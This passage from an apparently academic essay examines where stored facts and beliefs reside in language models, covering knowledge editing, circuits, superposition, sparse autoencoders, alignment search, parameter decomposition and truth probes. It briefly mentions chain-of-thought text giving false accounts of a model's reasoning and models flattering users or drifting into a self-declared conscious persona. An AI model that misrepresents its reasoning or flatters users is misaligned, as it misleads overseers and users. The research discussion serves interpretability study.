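Zihao Wang and Victor Veitch (2025) found something similar for a more general trait, a model's tendency to answer truthfully. They changed activations in attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention block. Once they had optimised the changes, randomly chosen heads worked about as well as those selected by a localisation method. A researcher who tested only the selected heads would have seen the model become more truthful and might have concluded that truthfulness was located there. Every such experiment therefore needs to test other sites for comparison.

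### What an edit leaves behind

Someone who learned that the Eiffel Tower had moved to Rome would also expect to find it on a list of Rome's landmarks. Edited models often get such implications wrong. In one test, Yunzhi Yao and colleagues (2023) changed a man's university from Trinity College to Harvard and checked whether the model also gave Boston, not Dublin, as the city where he studied. According to Niu and colleagues, editing methods succeeded on about 90 per cent of simple rewordings but only 50 per cent of implied facts like this one.

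Niu and colleagues added two tests and report that the methods did even worse on them. In one, a model edited to give Rome as the capital of Canada should also give Canada as the country whose capital is Rome. In the other, a model edited to give a new answer about who treats a toothache should give the same answer about tooth pain.

Some consequences of an edit do follow. Budding describes an edit that made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Berlin, after which the model wrote that a walker passes the Brandenburg Gate on the way to the tower. But Meng and colleagues acknowledged that their edits work in only one direction. "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits, so they infer that the model stores the two statements separately.

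If that is right, ROME may change a stored item, but a smaller one than the fact that the tower is in Paris. For Lewis, the belief is whatever state plays a role that includes answering both "Where is the tower?" and "Which tower is in Paris?" and drawing the obvious conclusions. The edited table plays only part of that role. It would be a core realiser of one habit of completion, and the state that plays the whole role would have to include other weights that the edit didn't change.

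### More than one route to an answer

Another way to look for a part is to remove it, but the model may have another part that can do the same job. Kevin Wang and colleagues (2022) found that when they disabled the attention heads that normally performed a grammatical task in a small language model, other heads took over. In 2023 Thomas McGrath and colleagues reported similar self-repair and called it the hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads.

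In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for such spares in the recall of facts. They studied 2,000 facts in each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers). Their example is the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the model should complete with "German".

They first found how many layers had to process Merkel's name. They copied the activation at the name from one layer into all the later layers, so that no later layer could add anything at that position. The earliest layer they could copy from while the model still answered "German" marked the point where processing of the name was complete. For the average fact, this was about layer 5 in Llama and layer 8 in Qwen.

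They then looked for layers the model didn't need. To skip a layer, they replaced the activations for Merkel's name with those for Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. If the model still answered "German", it didn't need what that layer computed about Merkel. They repeated this until they couldn't remove any more layers without losing the answer, and called the remaining set a path. Paths averaged 5.9 steps in Llama and 8.0 in Qwen, including the starting vector. A third of Llama's paths and more than three quarters of Qwen's skipped at least one layer.

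For most facts, the model didn't look up the answer at a single layer. But the steps can't all be places where the fact is stored, even if each one is necessary. Hochman and colleagues point out that a layer on the path may supply part of the answer, prepare the name so that another layer can supply it, or put the answer into a usable form.

When the researchers let the search continue into later layers, they found a second path for 80.1 per cent of Llama's facts and 82.7 per cent of Qwen's. These paths were longer and ended much deeper in the network. In about a third of cases, they could also join the start of one path to the end of the other and still get the right answer.

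If the model uses both routes, a fact may have two core realisers, and a researcher who disabled one could wrongly conclude that the fact had never depended on it. But it isn't clear that the model does use both. Hochman and colleagues say the deeper routes might be leftovers from training that work only when someone intervenes. If so, they tell us little about how the model normally retrieves the fact.

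Studies of circuits cover more of the network. A circuit is a set of attention heads and feed-forward blocks, with the connections between them, that together produce a behaviour. Wang and colleagues contrast the idea that knowledge is in particular regions with the idea that it is in the connections between them. As an example of the second, they give an account of how a model recalls that Dublin is the capital of Ireland. In this account, feed-forward blocks add information about Ireland at the word "Ireland", the relation is carried from the words "the capital of" to the end of the prompt, and attention heads in later layers pick out "Dublin". They also report that a circuit can sometimes do as well on a fact as the full model, or better. If so, the total realiser of that fact could be smaller than the whole network, though still spread over many layers.

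Some models do confine facts more tightly. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has several feed-forward blocks, called experts, and sends each word piece through only a few of them. Bandarkar and colleagues (2026) found a small number of experts associated with certain facts by comparing what such a model could recall in different languages. When they deactivated those experts, the model recalled the facts less accurately. This is evidence that the experts are part of a realiser, but one expert can be involved in recalling many facts, and other experts may still contribute to the same answer.

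### Changing the answer from outside

Engineers can also change what a model says about the tower without changing any of its weights. The simplest way, used in a method called IKE, is to write in the prompt that the tower has moved to Rome and give a few examples of how to use new information. Another method, SERAC, keeps a separate list of corrections and sends any question about one of them to a second, smaller model. GRACE stores its corrections in an added component that takes effect when an input resembles one it has stored.

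All of these control the model's answer about the tower, but the old fact can't be in the prompt or the added memory, because neither was there when the model learned that the tower is in Paris. SERAC's list stores the correction, so one could fairly say that "Rome" is located there. But if the engineer deletes the entry, the model outputs "Paris" again, so the old fact was still intact. A method can therefore control an answer without changing the place where the original fact is stored.

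Unlearning aims to make a model lose dangerous or private information, but an edit that replaces an answer may leave the old information in place. Li and colleagues (2026) tested editing methods for unlearning and found them only a partial substitute.

One way to check a search method is to put the information in a known place first. Ting-Yun Chang and colleagues (2024) made a model memorise a text by changing only a small, known set of weights, then tried several methods of finding them. The methods had some success. But when the researchers used them on texts a model had memorised in ordinary training, switching off the neurons the methods picked out also harmed the model's recall of other memorised texts.

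Hwiyeong Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model forgets information better when unlearning is restricted to the region that stores it. In controlled experiments where they knew that region, the restriction did not reliably improve the balance between forgetting the target information and keeping the rest, and changes to other regions could work as well. The place where a fact is stored therefore need not be the best place to remove it.

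## Does the answer depend on how the system is divided into parts?

Engineers usually look for a fact in a model's layers, attention heads and hidden units, but a fact may not fit these parts of the design. Someone who studied a country's rivers one province at a time would find sections of river in nearly every province but no complete river. Similarly, a fact that seems scattered over thousands of units might have a fairly compact realiser that researchers would see only if they divided the network differently.

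### Three landmarks in two units

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Nelson Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks can learn to represent more items than they have units. Suppose the activations of two units, which can be positive or negative, depend on which of three landmarks a prompt is about:

| Landmark | First unit | Second unit |
|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower | 0.71 | 0.71 |
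| Colosseum | −0.97 | 0.26 |
| Brandenburg Gate | 0.26 | −0.97 |

Each row is a point on a graph with one axis for each unit, and the arrow from the origin to that point is the landmark's direction. The three arrows are equally long and 120 degrees apart. Neither unit is specific to one landmark, so a value of 0.26 in the first unit could mean that the prompt is about the Brandenburg Gate, or that the tower's direction is active at about a third of its usual strength.

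A later part of the network can still tell the landmarks apart. To measure how strongly the tower is present, it multiplies the two activations by the tower's numbers, adds up the results and turns a negative total into zero:

Tower: 0.71 × 0.71 + 0.71 × 0.71 ≈ 1

Colosseum: 0.71 × (−0.97) + 0.71 × 0.26 ≈ −0.5, which becomes 0

Brandenburg Gate: 0.71 × 0.26 + 0.71 × (−0.97) ≈ −0.5, which becomes 0

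So each landmark is spread over both units but lies along one direction. However, landmarks interfere with each other when they appear together. If the tower and the Colosseum are both in a prompt, the activations add up to (−0.26, 0.97), and the reading for each falls to 0.5. If all three landmarks are in the prompt, the activations cancel out. This arrangement suits items that rarely occur together. A layer with thousands of units has room for far more directions than units, with much less overlap between directions than in this two-unit example.

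### Is a direction a place?

A direction on this graph is a proportion between the activity of the two units, not a direction inside the computer. For the tower, both units are equally active. The units have places on a chip, but the proportion has no place apart from theirs. The same two units represent all three landmarks, so location doesn't distinguish them.

A realiser doesn't need its own place, though, and two units being equally active is a physical state of the pair. An identity theorist can accept this too, because two states can share one place, as when a bell is both warm and ringing. She only has to give up the idea that a good enough map would show a separate spot for each item.

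Researchers often call such a direction a "feature". Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that people also use the word for what the direction represents. Philosophers call the direction the vehicle and what it represents the content. The distinction matters here because the model contains whatever represents the tower, not the tower itself, which is in Paris.

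### Looking for directions

A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

h ≈ s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + … + sₙdₙ

Here h is the list of activations, each d is a direction, and each s is how strongly that direction is present. Training adjusts the directions so that the sum matches h while most values of s stay at zero. With the three landmarks, a good autoencoder would find three directions in two units.

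*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a 2024 result from Adly Templeton and colleagues. They found a direction in Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet that became strongly active only for the Golden Gate Bridge, whether in pictures or in descriptions in many languages. When they held it at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model claimed to be the bridge, so the direction can affect what the model outputs. But the direction represents the bridge, not the fact that the bridge is in San Francisco, and it exists only while the model is processing something, so it is more like having the bridge in mind than knowing where it is.

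The directions an autoencoder finds also depend on the length of its list. Given a longer list, it often replaces one broad direction with several narrow ones. Researchers call this feature splitting. Williams and colleagues reply that this is a problem only if a network has one true division into parts. Biologists describe an animal in terms of organs, cells or molecules, and none of these is the only correct description.

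That is a good answer if each list describes something in the network, but a list might not. Researchers have compared trained autoencoders with partly random ones, which did about as well on several standard tests, including how easy the directions were to interpret and whether changing them had the intended effect. On artificial data made from known directions, an autoencoder can also reproduce the activations well while missing many of those directions. Passing such tests is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the network's own parts.

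Distributed alignment search starts with an algorithm that the network might be using and looks for directions that carry its intermediate results. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, apply it to a small network that sees two pairs of items and has to output "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. One algorithm for this checks the first pair, checks the second pair and compares the results. The search for "the first pair matches" goes as follows:

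1. Rotate the axes of one layer's activations and choose some of the new axes to stand for "the first pair matches".
2. Run the network on one input, replace the values on those axes with the values from another input, and rotate back.
3. Let the network finish, and check whether it gives the answer that the algorithm would give after the same swap.
4. Adjust the rotation so that the answers agree more often, and repeat.

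Rotating the axes of the landmark graph by 45 degrees puts the tower, which was spread over two units, on a single axis at (1, 0). But the Colosseum is then at (−0.5, 0.87), so changing the value on the tower's axis also disturbs the Colosseum. A rotation can't produce more axes than there are units.

Using rotations, Sutter and colleagues found the results of the two checks in the small network's early layers, but much less reliably in its third layer. This looks like evidence about where the network does the checks.

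A swap can also succeed by a route that the network doesn't normally use. Suppose one unit is at 1 for prompts about the tower and −1 for prompts about the Colosseum, but has no effect on later parts of the network. A second unit is at 0 for both, but a positive value would make a later layer produce "Paris". The network normally gets its answers without using either unit.

The tower prompt has the value 0.71 along the diagonal between the two axes, and the Colosseum prompt has −0.71. Giving the Colosseum prompt the tower prompt's value changes its activations from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). This turns on the second unit, so the network outputs "Paris". The diagonal therefore appears to represent the city, although the first unit never affects the output and the second never changes in normal use.

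According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025), Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues raised this problem in 2023. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied, among other things, that explanations found by distributed alignment search still help researchers predict and control a network. That defends the method as a tool, but a direction the network never normally uses isn't part of what realises its normal answers.

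In 2025 researchers at Anthropic trained components made of sparse features, like those of an autoencoder, to substitute for a language model's feed-forward blocks. For a given prompt, they could then draw an attribution graph, a diagram of how strongly each feature influences later features and the output. For a prompt asking for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the graph led from features for Dallas through features for Texas to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the activity for Texas with activity for California in the original model, the model answered "Sacramento".

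This is good evidence that the model had an intermediate step about Texas. It is weaker evidence about which parts carry out that step, because a substitute can produce the same results in a different way, just as a quartz clock can keep the same time as a pendulum clock without containing a pendulum. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) note in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that such substitutes can be wider than the original and use different functions, so they may compute things that the original couldn't.

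### Dividing the weights themselves

All these methods look for parts in activations, but a fact that lasts between prompts is presumably in the weights. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that if training puts a model's mechanisms into its weights, the weights are a natural place to search for them.

Parameter decomposition splits each table of weights into a sum of simpler tables, like the tower's share and the Colosseum's share of the small two-fact memory. Each share measures the input along a single direction, v, and adds a fixed output, u, in proportion to the result. For the tower, v is (1, −0.75) and u is (1, 1). For the Colosseum, v is (0, 1.25) and u is (1, −1). In general, the table W is

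W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

where Δ is whatever the components leave out.

We could work out the shares in the small memory because we knew its keys. In a real model nobody knows them, so researchers have to find the components by training. Bushnaq and colleagues set four requirements:

- The components add up to the original weights.
- The model needs as few of them as possible for any one input.
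- The needed components give the right output whichever of the others someone removes, wholly or partly.
- Each component is as simple as possible.

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced a version called attribution-based parameter decomposition. It estimates how much each component affects the output for a given input, then trains the few most important ones to reproduce that output by themselves. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) made the method practical for slightly larger models. Its version learns to predict which components can be removed and tests those predictions by removing components at random. The 2026 version also searches for the removals that would change the output most.

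Bushnaq and colleagues applied the 2026 version to a language model with four layers and 67 million weights. They found about 10,000 components in use, and the model needed an average of about 205 of them at each position in a text. In one attention block, a pair of components directed attention to recent word pieces in several heads at once. Someone who studied the heads separately could have mistaken this one mechanism for several.

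Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, studied how a model completes two lines that Python programmers often write, "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". The model had 12 layers and 85 million weights, not counting its word tables. They found 248 components that it used to complete these lines, some of which mattered for only one line and others for both. When they removed the components that mattered only for "np", the model could no longer complete that line but behaved almost exactly as before on other text.

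They also swapped the outputs, u, of matching components while leaving the directions those components read, v, unchanged. The model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", including in ordinary code. They had not trained the components to allow such swaps, so this is good evidence that the components correspond to real working parts of the model. But they tried the swap on only two pairs of components.

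Parameter decomposition comes closer than the other methods to addressing which part of the weights realises an ability. The components that a model needs for a prompt are a candidate for the total realiser, at least within the decomposed weights. Those that matter only for "np" are a candidate for the core realiser. But two components can each include a different share of every weight in the same table. So the method may identify the part of the weights that realises the completion without giving that part a separate location.

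These results come from models far smaller than today's leading ones, and the components are imperfect. When Bushnaq and colleagues ran only the components marked as needed, the four-layer model predicted text about as well as the original had after roughly a tenth of its training. They also searched for damaging ways to remove the unneeded components. A short search found removals that changed the model's predictions moderately, but a search 16 times as long found removals that changed them drastically. They don't think complete resistance to such removals is desirable, because many tiny effects from unneeded components can add up in rare combinations.

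The division also depends partly on chance. Vigouroux and Sharkey report that when researchers decomposed the four-layer model twice from different random starting points, the best-matching components had an average similarity of about 0.5, where 1 means identical directions. Their own targeted method gave closer agreement.

### Several explanations of one network

Méloux and colleagues tested whether only one explanation of a network meets the usual standards. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs was 1. The network was small enough for them to check every circuit.

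They found 85 circuits that did the task perfectly with the rest of the network removed. On average, they could interpret each circuit as a series of logical steps in about 536 ways. They also started from two algorithms and looked for each in the network, which gave 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. In further experiments with networks of various sizes, fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one perfect match, and none had exactly one interpretation of its circuits.

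The number of circuits is less of a problem than it seems, because a realiser has to be sufficient, and several sets of parts can each be sufficient. If a shelf has five brackets and any four could hold it up, there are five sufficient sets of four. We don't need to choose between them, because all five brackets are holding up the shelf.

The competing algorithms are harder to explain away. One way to do the task is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1, then whether only the second is. These methods produce different intermediate results, so there should be a fact about what the network computes along the way. But the task has only four basic input combinations, which gives researchers little evidence. The number of possible explanations fell as networks learned more tasks at once, up to about four, so richer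 behaviour may narrow the choice.

More than one candidate circuit may remain. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

Parameter decomposition rules out some false explanations, such as one with a made-up component for each training example. Each component might work alone, but together they would interfere. The method still can't settle every case. If two components can each produce "Paris" alone, a researcher could mark either one as needed and the other as removable, and both choices would pass the removal test. Vigouroux and Sharkey acknowledge that their method may miss mechanisms when a network has redundant components.

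### Could anything realise anything?

Sutter and colleagues proved a more general result about distributed alignment search. Suppose researchers may use any reversible mapping, however complicated, in place of a rotation. Then any network that solves a task matches any algorithm for that task, provided that:

- the possible inputs form a list, even an endless one;
- different inputs always produce different activations in every layer;
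- some activations in each layer would lead to each possible answer;
- the algorithm's steps can be fitted to the network's layers in order.

If every input leaves a different pattern of activations, a complicated enough mapping can identify the input from the pattern. It can then label the pattern with whatever intermediate result the algorithm would have at that point. After a swap, it can set the activations to ones that produce the answer the algorithm requires. The mapping therefore does most of the computation, and the network only has to give each input a distinct pattern and be able to produce each answer.

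The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, but their experiments included untrained language models with random weights, which couldn't. The task was to complete sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. With a flexible mapping, the untrained models matched an algorithm for this task perfectly. When the mapping was limited to rotations, the match improved roughly as a model learned.

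Putnam raised a similar problem in *Representation and Reality* (1988), where he argued that every ordinary object realises every program of a certain simple kind. Suppose a program alternates between state A and state B for four seconds. A rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, so we can call its states in the first and third seconds "A" and its states in the second and fourth "B". The rock then goes through the program's states in the right order. In 1990 John Searle made a similar claim about his wall, which he thought must contain some pattern of moving molecules with the structure of the word processor WordStar.

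For programs that take inputs, Putnam drew the weaker conclusion that any object that gives the right outputs for its inputs realises every program that would give the same outputs. Sutter and colleagues proved nearly the same thing about networks and algorithms. If Putnam was right, we learn no more from finding that a model realises an algorithm than we do from its behaviour, and its inner structure is irrelevant.

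David Chalmers replied in 1996 that an object realises a program only if it would also have behaved correctly in other circumstances. A calculator that has just added 2 and 2 would have shown 7 if someone had entered 3 + 4. Calling some of the rock's states "A" and others "B" doesn't establish what the rock would have done if it had started in a different state.

This rules out the rock, but it isn't enough for networks. Distributed alignment search tests what a network does when an intermediate result is different, and unrestricted mappings pass the test. Chalmers saw that an object with a clock and a dial with enough settings could satisfy his requirement for any program that takes no inputs. He therefore added that when a program's state has several parts, each should correspond to a separate part of the object. Unrestricted mappings meet this condition only after mixing all of a layer's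 activations, so the separate parts are in the mapping's output rather than in the network itself.

### What a mapping may do

Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complicated a mapping may be, but their results suggest some reasonable limits for claims about realisation. A mapping should work for inputs not used to construct it. Theirs failed this test when the sentences contained new names. It should also work much better on a trained network than on one with random weights, because otherwise its success may come from the mapping itself rather than from what the network has learned. Finally, a swap should put the network only into states that it enters in normal use, which would exclude the misleading diagonal between the two units.

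Allowing only rotations helps to meet these limits, but imperfectly. In some of Sutter and colleagues' experiments, even rotations scored higher than the network's own accuracy, so they may have added something. A network could also carry an intermediate result in a form that no rotation would reveal. Parameter decomposition avoids part of the problem because it needs no mapping from an algorithm. Its components are shares of the network's own weights, and any combination of them is another network of the same design.

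Identity claims may seem to avoid the problem, because identity doesn't depend on a mapping. If the stored fact about the tower is one state of the weights, it isn't also a different state, however well that other state maps onto the same algorithm. So an identity theorist must accept that at most one of the rival candidates is the stored fact, and can't treat them as equally correct for different purposes.

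But she still has to find out which state it is, and on Lewis's argument she does this by finding the state that fills the fact's causal role. If she may group physical states however she likes, almost any state could seem to fill it. Lewis's causal requirement helps, because a unit whose output nothing else uses can't cause the answer "Paris", however closely its activity follows the tower. She still needs a reason to count some groupings of physical states as real causes and others as inventions. Without one, her evidence for the identity could be trivial, even though the identity itself isn't.

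## When a stored fact counts as a belief, and whose belief it is

Researchers could know exactly which state of a language model carries the information that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and still not have found a belief, because belief is only one of several attitudes a system might take to the same content. A novelist whose character thinks the tower is in Lyon, for example, has to keep that idea in mind without believing it. People can also doubt a proposition, suppose it for the sake of argument or hope that it is true.

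Content and attitude may even depend on different parts of a model. *Belief–Reality Separation Lives in Routing over a Shared Value Slot*, a project page, describes tests of three language models on what a character believes and what is true. The models seemed to use the same "slot", a set of directions in their activations, for both. Swapping the slot's contents between the two kinds of question moved the models' answers 87 to 95 per cent of the way. A separate "router" selected between belief and reality. If this is right, someone who found only the slot might read off "blue" without knowing whether that was the real colour or what the character mistakenly believed.

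### From a correct answer to a belief

Engineers often count a model as knowing a fact if it completes one sentence correctly. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, point out that a model may complete "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin" but "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" with "Hamburg". On the strictest definition of belief they discuss, which no person meets, a model believes a claim only if it also believes everything that follows from the claim and nothing that conflicts with it. On a more realistic definition, it must believe only the relevant consequences. For example, if it believes a footballer plays for a Miami club, it must also believe he lives in Miami.

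Representing something takes less than believing it. In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) says that an internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing and helps to cause reliable behaviour that depends on the information. For example, a map of Toronto carries information about the streets and about which ink the printer had in stock. A traveller uses only the information about the streets to find her way, so for her the map represents only the streets. Yetman leaves open whether a language model's representations are beliefs.

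A stored fact may count as a belief only if the system is disposed to act on it, as Goldstein and Levinstein argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* They think the evidence that models represent the world is strong. In one experiment, researchers trained a small model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. A probe then classified each square as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. When researchers changed the activations for a square, the model's moves suited the changed board. But a believer also acts on its beliefs to get what it wants, and Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence that models have stable goals suggestive in games but inconclusive overall.

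### Looking for a mark of truth

If a model believes some sentences and not others, its activations might mark the difference. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions that such a mark should meet, each to a reasonable degree:

- **Accuracy:** what a probe reads from it is mostly right on subjects where the model should have true beliefs.
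- **Coherence:** the readings fit together. If the model strongly believes that Paris is in France, it should strongly disbelieve that Paris is not in France, and rewording a sentence shouldn't change the result.
- **Uniformity:** the same way of reading it works across subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- **Use:** the model relies on it in producing its output.

Early probes show why accuracy isn't enough. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that separated true sentences from false ones very well, but their test sentences contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France" to a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, roughly chance, even when the probes had trained on other negated sentences.

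Researchers can test for coherence even when they don't know the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent believer won't be confident that it is both even and odd. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues searched for a truth direction mainly by looking for coherence, and their method also broke down on negations. But a consistent novel is coherent too. Herrmann and Levinstein add that a probe might pick up "most Westerners believe this" instead of "this is true", in which case it would have found the model's representation of other people's beliefs.

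More recent probes do better. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested for all four conditions. They report high accuracy in large models, moderate coherence, and truth directions that were consistent across subjects when the probes were trained on varied data. Changing activations along those directions reliably changed what the models did, which Mendozza and Søgaard count as evidence of use. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because an intervention can work through a route that the model doesn't normally use.

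A harder problem is that the mark can reverse. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, looked for a direction for factuality in Gemma 3, a model with 27 billion weights. They gave it yes/no questions with each answer filled in, and trained a probe to score how factual each answer looked from the activations. Their measure adds up, over all the questions,

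score of the right answer − score of the wrong answer

If the right answer to a question scores 2 and the wrong answer scores −1, that question adds 3. If the scores are swapped, it adds −3.

Their first direction reversed when a user said it was "opposite day" and the conversation included a few deliberately wrong answers. It had apparently been tracking which answer the model was supposed to give. They therefore trained a new probe that also used opposite-day examples, so that it would have to track the facts regardless of which answer the game required.

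The new direction also reversed, but only for some questions. The researchers replayed a conversation in which a chatbot discusses its own consciousness, and another in which it talks about chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. Scores for general questions, such as whether sound travels through a vacuum, stayed roughly the same. For questions about the topic of the conversation, wrong answers came to score higher than right ones. This happened even though a different model had written the chatbot's lines. A science-fiction story had a much weaker effect when the prompt presented it explicitly as a story.

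Herrmann and Levinstein would say that a direction fails uniformity if its meaning flips from one subject to another. A flip from one conversation to another causes the same difficulty, because a probe trained before the flip would read "true" afterwards where it should read "false". However, a person may change her mind after talking to a persuasive friend, and a good probe of her beliefs should register the change. So the flip counts against the probe only if the model's beliefs stayed the same. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model may be playing a role that fits the conversation. In that case, whether any belief changed depends on whether the beliefs belong to the model or to the role.

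### Recording attitudes as well as contents

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, sets the explicit goal of finding an AI system's attitudes to propositions. He wants researchers to build a "thought logger" that records what those attitudes are and which propositions they are about. A log for a chess program might list the goal of winning, a judgement with probability 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, and then the goal of making that move. A complete log may be impossible, because someone who believes that the tower is in Paris arguably also believes that it is in Paris or Lyon, in Paris or Rome, and so on without end. The log could instead cover only active attitudes, or answer queries about particular ones.

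None of the four methods Chalmers assessed can do this yet. Causal tracing at least deals with whole propositions, such as "the tower is in Paris". But researchers have to choose each proposition in advance, the results depend heavily on wording, and no one has extended the method to goals or probabilities. It also relies almost entirely on an activation's effect on the output rather than on the information the activation carries.

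Probing has the opposite emphasis, so he thinks it works best when researchers also intervene, as they did with Othello. A 2024 method can read "Greg lives in Italy" from a model's activations with one probe for names, another for countries and a third that matches names to countries. But to train a probe for truth, researchers need to know which propositions are true, which is easy for an invented miniature world and much harder for the real one. It isn't clear how to train a similar probe for goals.

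Sparse autoencoders can find directions that nobody thought to look for, but only just under half of the directions in the study of Claude 3 Sonnet seemed interpretable. Many of those may stand for concepts, but a list of active concepts isn't a proposition. "Eiffel Tower" and "Lyon" could both be active while a model places the tower in Lyon or while it corrects someone who does. A direction may not even stand for a concept the model is using. One that is active when a model flatters its user might be part of a tendency to flatter, just as a person can be a flatterer without thinking about flattery.

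Chain of thought is the text that some models write out before answering. It consists of sentences and can state goals and probabilities, but it often gives a false account of what led to the answer, and it leaves out a great deal. The later attribution graph that runs from Dallas through Texas to Austin gets closer to showing a model's reasons, but a step labelled "Texas" is still a concept without an attitude such as belief or desire.

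Chalmers thinks a network can have propositional attitudes even if its design isn't based on them and it contains no sentence-like representations. He doesn't require each attitude to have its own location, so a thought logger could list two facts separately even if they were stored in the same weights. An ideal log would name the mechanism behind each attitude where possible, but an entry could be correct without that. He also allows for "generalised" attitudes that don't require a mind. A thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and aim for 70, whether or not it believes or wants anything.

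This makes his programme compatible with the whole-system view of Baker and Schwitzgebel, although his evidence comes from inside the system. A log of what the model believes could be correct even if those beliefs had no particular location in it.

### Weights, activations and the memory of a conversation

Chalmers, too, places standing beliefs in a network's weights and occurrent ones in its activations. The truth probes described above read activations, so they can show at most that a model is treating a sentence as true at that moment, not that it has a standing belief. Editing weights bears more directly on standing beliefs, but editing studies usually measure the model's answers, which don't show whether it believes them.

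The division between weights and activations has an awkward middle case. Suppose a user mentions at the start of a long conversation that her train to Paris leaves at nine, and the model uses this an hour later. The information persists while the model processes other things, as a standing belief does, but no weights have changed.

It persisted because the model keeps some of its activations. At each word piece, every attention block computes a key, which works like an index entry, and a value, which carries information that later positions can use. The computer stores both in the KV cache. So if the model has a standing belief about the train, that belief would be in these stored activations and last only as long as the conversation.

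Engineers sometimes delete the cache and rebuild it later by running the model on the written record of the conversation. Until then, the departure time exists only in that record. Anyone who thinks the address in Otto's notebook is part of his memory has a similar reason to count the record as part of the model's memory.

### Who would the believer be?

A belief is somebody's belief, and a language model offers several candidates for the somebody. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, compare them. Each would put the belief in a different place:

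| Believer | What it is | Where its beliefs could be |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The design and weights, considered apart from any machine | Nowhere, or in every copy |
| Physical installation | Particular hardware running the model | In that hardware |
| Forward pass | One run of the model, which predicts one word piece | In the machines that carry out that run |
| Virtual instance | One model's part in one conversation | In whichever machines handle the conversation |
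| Thread | A conversation, even if one model takes over from another | In the machines of each model in turn |
| Persona | A stable character that a model adopts | In the mechanisms that produce the character |

According to Beckmann and Butlin, Chalmers favours the thread as the believer. He thinks whatever we talk to should last for the whole conversation, but a service may switch models partway through. He rejects the model because it is abstract, doesn't change during a conversation and behaves too differently from one conversation to the next. He also rejects the physical installation, because the first reply may come from a server in New York and the next from one in Texas, and each server handles many conversations at once.

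Beckmann and Butlin object that a new model can't use the old model's cache and has to build its own from the written record. Their example is Claude completing a couplet after "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". A direction for "rabbit" became active before Claude began the second line, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", and apparently guided it towards that ending. If another model took over after "His hunger", it might plan a different ending, such as "habit". It would then be continuing the same text with a new plan, which looks more like one mind replacing another than one mind continuing.

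Jonathan Birch argues that successive forward passes in a conversation share only the written record and similar weights, which is too little to make them stages of one mind. He calls the lasting conversational partner an illusion. He is writing about consciousness, and he thinks the only plausible candidates for being conscious are single forward passes and physical installations.

The cache is a good reason to think he underestimates the connections. In Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers, the prediction at the 101st word piece can draw on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 separate links to earlier positions, each carrying 128 numbers. This objection is stronger for belief than for consciousness, because storing information and using it later is much of what we would expect of a belief but may have little to do with being conscious.

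Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman start from interpretationism, the view that something has beliefs and desires if attributing them predicts its behaviour well enough. It is hard to predict the model as a whole this way because it behaves so differently in different conversations, but we can often predict a single instance by assuming that it wants to be helpful, honest and harmless and to achieve whatever goals the prompt gives it.

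Those assumptions fail when the character in a conversation changes. Some users have found that a long conversation can lead a model to describe itself, without being told to, as a conscious being with wishes of its own. Chalmers calls this character Aura. We would predict better if we knew that the conversation had moved from the assistant to Aura, so interpretationism itself seems to favour distinguishing the two.

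Beckmann and Butlin therefore add personas to the list of candidates. Their evidence is persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations associated with traits such as malice or flattery. Changing activations along one of these directions changes the model's behaviour on many unrelated subjects. In one study, researchers had three models play 275 roles, from "analyst" to "ghost". In one model, four directions accounted for 70 per cent of the differences between the roles.

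In a small experiment, Beckmann and Butlin took a conversation in which a model had taken on the persona Aura and edited only the part of the cache that stored the model's own replies. Before the edit, the model answered "who are you?" by calling itself a "ghost in the machine" in all ten trials. Afterwards, it called itself a language model in all ten. So the persona seems to last partly because the model draws on stored activations from its earlier replies.

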